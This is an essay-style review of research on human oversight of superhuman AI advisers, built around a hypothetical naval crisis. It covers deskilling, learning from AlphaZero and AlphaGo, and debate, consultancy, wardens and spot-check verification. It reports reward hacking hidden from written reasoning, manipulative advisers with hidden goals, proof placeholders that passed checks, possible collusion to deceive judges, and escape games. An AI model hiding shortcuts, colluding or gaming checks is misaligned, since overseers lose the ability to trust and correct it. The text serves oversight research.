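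Studies since the meta-analysis have found similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those without it had 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The Kickstarter forecasts that Csaszar and colleagues collected followed the same pattern. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so there are probably fewer questions on which a human override improves the average answer.

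The average in the table counts every mistake equally, but at Minab some mistakes were much worse than others. Holding back a missile for an hour while somebody looked up the address would have done little harm, even if 999 of 1,000 such searches had found nothing. A reviewer can also ask for another look without reversing the decision, which avoids most of the spoiled answers. This works best when delay does little harm and one kind of mistake is clearly worse. In the strait case, neither condition holds for the minister, because staying and leaving could each start a war, and waiting past the twelve hours amounts to staying.

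### What explanations do to the reader

Having an AI explain its advice, so that people can see when its reasons are bad, does not always improve their decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, because the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

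*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a case where explanations do help. Across five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In hard mazes, a highlighted path reduced this over-reliance, because following the path was much quicker than solving the maze. People also over-relied on the AI less when explanations were simpler or when they could earn more money for being right. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against what they would gain from it.

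A highlighted path is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can see whether it runs through a wall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most don't. When an AI marks which words in a hotel review seemed suspicious, the reader learns something about the AI but little about whether the review is fake. This seems right, and it explains why the results conflict. If the fleet system cites an intercepted message to show that the neighbour expects a blockade, an officer can find that message and read it. But if the system writes only that the neighbour's conduct is "consistent with" fear of a blockade, the officer has a reason to agree but no source to check.

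Language models write fluent explanations, and people may trust them more when they are longer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct, even though the answers were no more accurate. People were also generally more confident in the answers than the models' internal estimates warranted. This overconfidence was smaller when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect those estimates.

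Seeing a model's reasoning can still give people grounds to doubt its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on the wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. A stronger model will presumably contradict itself less often, so readers will get fewer such warnings. Its stated reasons may also not be its real ones.

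Changing when people see AI advice may reduce over-reliance more than improving the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's. Others had to wait for the advice or click to request it. All three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. They mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People liked the most effective designs least, so a software company that competes on user satisfaction would be tempted to leave them out.

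Under the first design, a minister would write down a preliminary judgement on the fleet, with reasons, before opening the analysis. This might take half an hour. The minister would then at least have something to compare with the system's recommendation, and any disagreement would help the minister decide where to spend the other eleven and a half hours. The danger, as with the radiologists, is that people become attached to their first impression and give better advice too little weight.

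### Skills that fade

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice takes skill, which people may lose if they stop using it. The clearest warning comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

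A fall of that size in three months is alarming if the AI caused it. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned, the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things. It is unknown whether such a loss would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

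Some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation a piece at a time. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

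The skills that faded are the ones strategic understanding depends on. A minister needs to know where the plan stands, what comes next and when a source has stopped being reliable. More hopefully, pilots who kept following what the automation was doing seem to have kept more of their ability to take over, even though they used it for most of every flight. But this is a correlation among only 16 pilots, and causation might run the other way, since a pilot who finds navigation easy may also find it easier to stay interested.

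People who rely on AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete a task with a software library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster. Within that group, programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored well, while those who handed over the work scored badly. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious.

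*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) provides firmer evidence about design, from a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but did 17 percent worse than them in a later exam where no one could use it. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of simply giving the answer. These students improved even more during practice and did about as well in the exam as those without AI, but no better.

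Losing a skill matters more when the software that replaced it could become unavailable. Few people regret that accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators are cheap and reliable. But the neighbour across the strait would try to jam a military system, corrupt its data or cut its power in the first hours of a war. The officers would then have to plan the fleet's return themselves, and if they had spent ten years approving the system's plans, they might have no experience of making their own.

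## Can people learn to understand a system that outperforms them?

Professional Go players have had access to programs stronger than they are since about 2017, and their play has improved. Pilots and doctors who lose skills usually have a machine doing part of their daily work, whereas a Go professional can study with a program before a tournament but has to play without it. The program therefore helps only if the player learns from it.

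### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo played its famous move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Early in a game, professionals usually play on the third or fourth line from the edge, because a stone on the fifth line tends to leave the opponent too much territory beneath it. AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line anyway and won the game.

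Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, quote Lee as saying that AlphaGo made him realise he "must study Go more". To see whether professionals learned anything, they analysed 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, another superhuman program, estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two estimates meant a better human decision. They measured a game's novelty by how soon it departed from all previous games in their records.

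The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the move that broke with precedent scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09, so players had become much better at playing new moves.

They could have achieved some of this by memorising openings the program recommended, but quality also rose among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from its recommendations. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.

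The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a superhuman program, so something else may have contributed, but the timing makes AI the obvious explanation. It is less clear that the players understand more, because the researchers measured only their moves. A professional may have learned to recognize good positions without being able to say what makes them good.

### Teaching grandmasters

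A chess experiment came closer to testing understanding. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and then teach them to four grandmasters.

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept only positions where the two disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
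2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger at every step of the chosen line. In mathematical terms, they sought a list of numbers *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity in the chosen and rejected lines. For ideas that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
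3. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the pattern, and kept the pattern only if this pupil then did better on new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27 percent of the remainder because the patterns were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained. Most of the others may have been familiar ideas or specific to a single position, so their removal doesn't show that people can't understand 98 percent of what AlphaZero has learned.

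The pupils included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title the following year. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Since each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and 24 of 52 afterward. The study had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players.

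The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they understood. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack, which provoked the opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still stand better. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained that the detour was clever because it provoked the pawn move, and described how White could exploit that. AlphaZero had supplied only sequences of moves, so the grandmaster had to work out the explanation.

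Other lessons failed, including one on using extra space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but rejected the right move in a new puzzle afterwards, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The grandmasters may have learned the idea but not yet trusted it over the principles they grew up with.

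### A disproof that people rewrote

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point far from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns those distances of 5 into 1. Larger grids allow distances with still more neighbours, though the number rises very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough.

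On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The model worked by itself, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI checked the result, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Nine mathematicians then published what they called a "digested" version of the proof, with their own reflections, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

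The construction replaces the grid of ordinary whole numbers with grids built from larger and larger number systems. A system of size *f* gives a set of at most *C*ᶠ points, each with an average of at least *a*ᶠ neighbours at distance 1, where *a* and *C* are fixed numbers above 1. If the set has *n* points, the average number of neighbours is therefore at least *n*^ε, with ε = log *a* / log *C*. Erdős had thought a fixed power of *n* impossible. The ε in the digested proof is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive number is enough.

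The nine also simplified the argument. The model's version used several prime numbers, but after reading it Will Sawin saw that one, such as 101, would do. He then raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026). In the companion paper, he explained why people had missed the idea. The natural approach is to pick one larger number system and let the grid grow, but every system then gives Erdős's old answer, so there is no hint that the choice matters. He also showed where the method runs into serious obstacles on two related problems. Sawin clearly understands the disproof by Hills's standard, since he can explain the argument and draw further conclusions from it.

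Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He thinks an expert could have worked out much of this proof after being told to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try a sequence of ever larger number systems. A result can therefore surprise every specialist and still need little explanation. The same measure could apply to military advice. If the case for withdrawing the fleet rests on the neighbour's fear of a blockade, an admiral might be able to work out much of the rest from one sentence about that fear.

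This was an easy case, however. Arul Shankar called the proof very "human", and Victor Wang said it was fairly easy to check because the digested argument was only a few pages long. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

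### Proved but not understood

A proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, removes much of Wood's worry. The software confirms that every step follows, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it, so a reader knows that the theorem follows from the assumptions as both are written in the file. Someone still has to check that the theorem as written means what people think it means, and that the assumptions are true.

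*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof. This version assumes two older theorems, whose statements the researchers compared by hand with the published sources. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes an automated attempt that went wrong. Lean's library lacked some of the required number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the computer's check but proved nothing.

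Even a perfect Lean file leaves most readers unable to say why the theorem is true. Like the 3,000-page fleet analysis, it includes every step, but a reader also needs to know which few steps contain the idea, why the obvious approach fails and what else the idea might solve. The nine mathematicians explained this in a short paper. AI can help with such explanations too. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wrote his own simplified account, *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, and said that AI tools had been useful for summarising the arguments and explaining the background.

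By September, Tao and other mathematicians feared that results were arriving too fast for this. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that Tao (2026) published on his blog, 25 Fields medallists accepted that AI could now solve major open problems. They objected that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A famous problem is valuable partly because solving it usually requires people to invent new ideas, which others then simplify and teach. If companies compete to produce answers, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in understanding.

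Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding also matters for a practical reason: without it, people don't know what to ask, so they cannot simply ask for the answers they need. Likewise, a minister who doesn't understand the strait may never ask whether coastguard vessels could replace the warships.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. He says that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, and that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He adds that it may take "a village" to interpret what an AI produces. He is probably right that a community can understand more than any of its members, but it still needs time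 to interpret the results, and the medallists complain that nobody is giving it that time.

### Studying a crisis before it comes

Go, chess and mathematics show that people can understand some things they could not have found, which partly answers Hill and Blair's argument from move 37. Strategy is harder in one respect that more study won't fix. An admiral could follow the whole case for withdrawal and still not know whether the neighbour really fears a blockade, whereas a mathematician who follows every step of a proof knows that the result is correct.

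Schut and colleagues think that because AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, it chooses moves as if its opponent had the same knowledge and skill. Human players look for moves that will make a particular opponent go wrong, and they often choose simpler positions they know they can handle. The minister might do the same. If withdrawing the fleet is best only when followed by forty precisely timed moves that only the system can plan, a simpler strategy could be safer, especially if the neighbour might cut the system's power.

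Learning also takes time. It took the Go professionals years, and the minister has only twelve hours. An optimist would reply that officers can study most of the strait crisis for years beforehand, including the depth of the channel, the range of the missiles and the ally's interests. In peacetime, the navy could give the system hundreds of versions of the crisis and pick out those where its advice differs from doctrine. Officers would write down their own answers, study the system's analysis and then try new versions, much as the grandmasters did. On the night, they would already know which conditions usually lead the system to favour leaving, and could spend the twelve hours finding out whether those conditions hold.

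This seems right for a large part of strategy. The minister wouldn't need to become a grandmaster, because officers who had learned the system's reasoning could explain it in an ordinary briefing. The Go results are encouraging because professionals improved even in positions nobody had seen before.

Scoring the officers would be a problem. Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable because AlphaZero wins. Nobody has a comparable reason to treat a strategic system's answers as correct, so officers trained this way might learn to repeat its mistakes. They would also need to practise arguing against its answers. The system may also change faster than they can study it. AlphaZero stayed the same throughout the lessons, whereas the Pentagon is in a hurry to adopt each new model. Officers could still use what they had learned about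 the strait after an update, but they might have to relearn how the system behaves.

Officers also cannot study in advance what the neighbour's leaders will believe on the night, even if years of preparation have taught them that the whole case depends on those beliefs.

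## Can a less able judge check a more able adviser?

If the case for withdrawing the fleet depends on what the neighbour's leaders believe tonight, the minister has to judge a claim that no officer could have worked out alone. Two findings from 2026 suggest that it isn't enough to ask the system for its reasons and check whether they hold up. A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, and AI can argue more persuasively than champion debaters.

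### What the adviser writes

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system reached its answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It cites research in which models' step-by-step reasoning omitted factors that had biased the answer.

Training can make this worse. Developers train models partly by trial and error, scoring each attempt, and models sometimes find shortcuts that score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote while reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that the model came to use terms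 associated with shortcuts 61 percent less often. But signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run whose scoring ignored the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts really increased by 26 percent, it would take 126 at the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google did not use this run in any model it deployed, but a government buying a decision-support system should still ask whether the developer ever penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

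A false account is more dangerous if it is convincing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy in typed conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved strangers' agreement 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something else did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

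The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to about 51 words a message. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could produce.

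The experts in this study competed with AI to persuade members of the public. An admiral might be harder to persuade, since AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. It is also often right to be persuaded when the facts are true. But the minister can't treat being convinced as a sign that the advice is good. Limiting the system to short answers at a human pace would help, although it would still argue about as well as a coached champion.

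### Two advisers and a small dispute

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a less able judge assess the work of a more able AI system. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018.

1. The judge receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two equally capable AI systems, often copies of the same model, each defend one answer.
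3. They make arguments and attack each other's over several rounds.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Developers can also use the judge's verdicts to train the models. If true answers win more often, this training should make the models more likely to argue honestly.

Debate's supporters believe it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A chain of reasoning that leads to a false conclusion must contain at least one bad step. The opponent can point to that step, and if the first system defends it with another argument, the opponent can point to the bad step in that argument too. The dispute keeps shrinking until the judge can settle it. If each round halves the disputed material, 12 rounds reduce 3,000 pages to less than one page. The judge never has to read the rest, because the opponent would have had a reason to raise any bad step there.

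In the strait example, one system might argue for withdrawing the fleet and another for keeping it there. The first system claims that the neighbour's missiles could sink the ships and that the neighbour's leaders expect a blockade. The second accepts the claim about the missiles but denies that anyone expects a blockade. The first responds that the neighbour is storing fuel, that its merchant ships have left the strait, and that an intercepted message from its naval staff reads "when they close the strait". The second replies that the neighbour stores fuel every autumn and that the ships left because a storm is coming. It adds that the message was mistranslated and actually reads "if they close the strait". The first system concedes that its case is weak without the message. The minister can then ask a linguist to check the translation of that sentence and ignore most of the 3,000 pages.

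Such a debate could also give the minister some strategic understanding. It has identified a premise the recommendation depends on and a piece of evidence that would undermine it, which is much of what the second and third tests require.

But the example is convenient because the dispute comes down to one sentence that the linguist can check. Unlike a proof, a strategic argument may rest on fifty clues, none of them essential. The two systems might agree about every clue but disagree about how much the clues show together, and the minister would then have no single sentence to send to the linguist.

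A related problem, which researchers call an obfuscated argument, arises when an argument is wrong but neither side can say where. Suppose the first system estimates the risk of war by multiplying 200 numbers, each of them 1 percent too high. The result is about 7.3 times what it should be (1.01²⁰⁰). The opponent may suspect that the total is far too high, but any single number it challenges will look fine to the minister, who can't tell this calculation from an honest adviser's sound one. Later theoretical work has tried to design debates that resist this problem. One 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, offers guarantees for idealised debaters, but it hasn't been tried on anything like a military crisis.

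Debate also depends on the two systems really opposing each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy is closer than debate to how a minister uses an adviser today. In most experiments, researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. This gives debate an advantage, because the judge hears the correct answer defended in every debate but in only half the consultancies.

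### How judges have done

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test with human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose the statement that seemed true, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, so each method had only about 100 judges. The researchers also tested AI judges, all of which were weaker than the debater on standard benchmarks.

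| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, while questioning a consultant made judges more confident but not more accurate. The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below chance. This was partly because the researchers had made sure that about half the judges held a false belief about the topic. Random guessing would have raised the group's score to 50 percent, and with about 100 judges, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than that. The consultancy group started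 at about 50 percent, so guessing would not have raised its score. The debates probably did teach people something, but a minister would want a judge who is right much more often than 58 percent of the time.

The study also suggests ways to get more accurate verdicts from human judges. People who had read debates judged correctly 61 percent of the time overall, and 75 percent of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did in only about a quarter of judgements. Combining separate votes helped, but group discussion added nothing. The minister might therefore do better to have several officers read the debate and record their verdicts separately before they meet.

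Among the AI judges, debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 and hurt Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with debate, but that could have been chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information. The stronger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to gain. Earlier experiments fit this explanation. Debate helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters had read, but it helped much less when judges could see everything.

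A minister with twelve hours to read 3,000 pages is in some ways like a judge who can't see the text. Debate could help by pointing the minister to the important passages. It would help less if the minister had read those passages but couldn't tell what followed from them, which is the harder problem when an adviser reasons better than its user.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this harder case with programming problems and logic puzzles. An AI judge saw the problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. In consultancy, the stronger model then argued for its own answer, right or wrong. Making the model defend an answer it thought false would have biased the comparison against consultancy. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

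Debate helped in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these two differences are a sensible explanation, and they should be easy to test for before a government relies on debate. Officers could set the system problems with known answers, measure whether its critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than they do, and record whether they check its claims.

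The gain came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which they had endorsed too readily after hearing only one side. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on repeated rounds to narrow the dispute, but it is useful to anyone short of time. In the strait, one independent critique of the case for withdrawal might give the minister most of the benefit of a full debate.

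### What happens as the gap grows

These experiments compare judges and advisers at one moment. They don't measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows, which is what matters if AI keeps improving and people don't. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with four games between AI models, in which a "guard" tries to catch or resist a more capable opponent.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). A guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. But general ability may not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so they also estimated how each side's skill changed as models became more capable overall.

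They then considered a chain of guards, in which people use a weak model they trust to check a slightly stronger one, then use that model to check a still stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51 percent (0.8³ = 0.512). The estimated chances of success below assume a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game.

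| Game | What the guard must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

All four rates fell further when the system being checked was stronger. Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading a judge. Debate's 51.7 percent is probably less reassuring than it looks, because guessing between two answers would be right about half the time.

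The exact figures shouldn't guide policy. The guards were all AI models, most of them now old, and the researchers measured general ability using a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked, and the flaws that worked were no harder to spot. The differences between games are more useful, because they suggest that whoever designs the checks can give the checker an advantage, and that a method that works against today's adviser needs to be tested again on the next one.

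### Advisers that cooperate

Debaters try to win, and the winning argument isn't always the most informative. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried a method closer to mediation. When two AI advisers disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that explains why they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker AI judge gives the final answer.

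On difficult exam questions, judges using this method were right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after an ordinary debate. The improvement is large, but the judge may contribute little of it. Suppose the advisers converge on the right answer in 55 percent of cases, converge on a wrong one in 25 percent and remain split in 20 percent. A judge who always accepts their agreement and otherwise tosses a coin will be right 65 percent of the time. A judge who settles every remaining dispute correctly will be right only 75 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that when advisers usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on the advisers.

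This makes cooperation attractive when the advisers are honest and the judge is weak. It is risky when the advisers are dishonest, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally reason reliably and follow instructions. A minister might do best to have the advisers cooperate but also report each point on which one of them changed its position, and why. If the second system drops its objection to withdrawal because of one intercepted message, the minister should hear about that message even though the systems now agree.

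### A third system that gives warnings

Another approach is to leave the adviser unchanged and have a separate system monitor the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who made four kinds of decision with an AI's help: whom to hire, which investment fund to choose, which strategy to present to a board, and how much of their computer to let a coding assistant see. In half of each person's decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering an investor towards a fund with high fees. For some participants, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation. It couldn't block messages or see the adviser's private reasoning.

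The manipulative AI succeeded in 65.4 percent of decisions without the warden and 30.4 percent with it, even though the warden was a weaker model than the manipulator. This is encouraging, because noticing that someone is applying pressure may take less ability than working out the right decision. A warden could point out, for example, that the fleet system has mentioned the twelve-hour deadline nine times but has not answered the minister's question about the ally.

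The warden also made people suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Some of this suspicion did little harm, as when people gave the coding assistant only the files it needed. But the warden also cast doubt on honest discussion of trade-offs, which makes up most of strategic advice. In the hiring task, it too often treated a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest adviser's focus on average returns as a possible trick and encouraged some people's fear of the worst case.

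As with human reviewers, whether the warden is worth using depends on how common bad advice is. In 10,000 decisions where one adviser in 100 has a hidden goal, the warden would prevent about 35 successful manipulations and spoil about 850 honest recommendations. If every mistake mattered equally, the warden would do more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five was manipulative. The warden's warning should therefore prompt the minister to check a particular claim, and shouldn't count as evidence that the opposite claim is true.

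### Accepting a claim without seeing inside

Zhang and colleagues ask how a judge could safely accept a single adviser's claim without trusting its explanation or knowing how it works. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover of unlimited ability that may be lying. The verifier gains confidence by using tests that a liar would probably fail.

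In their version, the claim stays fixed while a person asks for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. The method has two error rates, the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one.

A standard test for whether a computer has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly shows how a less able judge can check a more able adviser. The checker uses a random list of zeros and ones to compare the two sides of the equation, which takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. If the answer is wrong, each random test exposes the error at least half the time, wherever it is, so a wrong answer passes *k* independent tests with probability at most 0.5ᵏ. But people make mistakes, and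 if the checker wrongly fails a correct answer in 2 percent of tests, a correct answer passes all *k* tests with probability 0.98ᵏ.

| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | 2% |
| 3 | at most 12.5% | about 6% |
| 5 | at most 3.1% | about 10% |
| 10 | at most 0.1% | about 18% |

For simplicity, the table leaves out slips that let a wrong answer through, which the full theory includes. A person who wanted both error rates at or below 10 percent would choose four or five checks. Tired people make more slips, so a long review can be worse than the table shows. Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can meet both targets when one large check would take more effort than the person can give.

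The guarantee holds whatever the adviser says, but only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose the fleet system claims that its withdrawal schedule meets 1,000 requirements for fuel, escorts and berths. If the schedule breaks only one of them, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the problem, and 60 such checks would miss it about 94 percent of the time. Spot checks work well when a false claim has to fail in many places, but a deceptive adviser would try to make it fail in only one. With 30 ships, checking the fuel of every ship would be simpler than sampling.

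The claim that the neighbour's leaders expect a blockade seems harder to check. It is either true or false, but nobody knows how likely a question about the intercepted message would be to expose a false version. The claim that withdrawing is the right decision may not be definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to claims that are. Their simulations also used AI in place of the human verifier, and the results varied between tasks and models, so the slip rates of real officers remain unknown.

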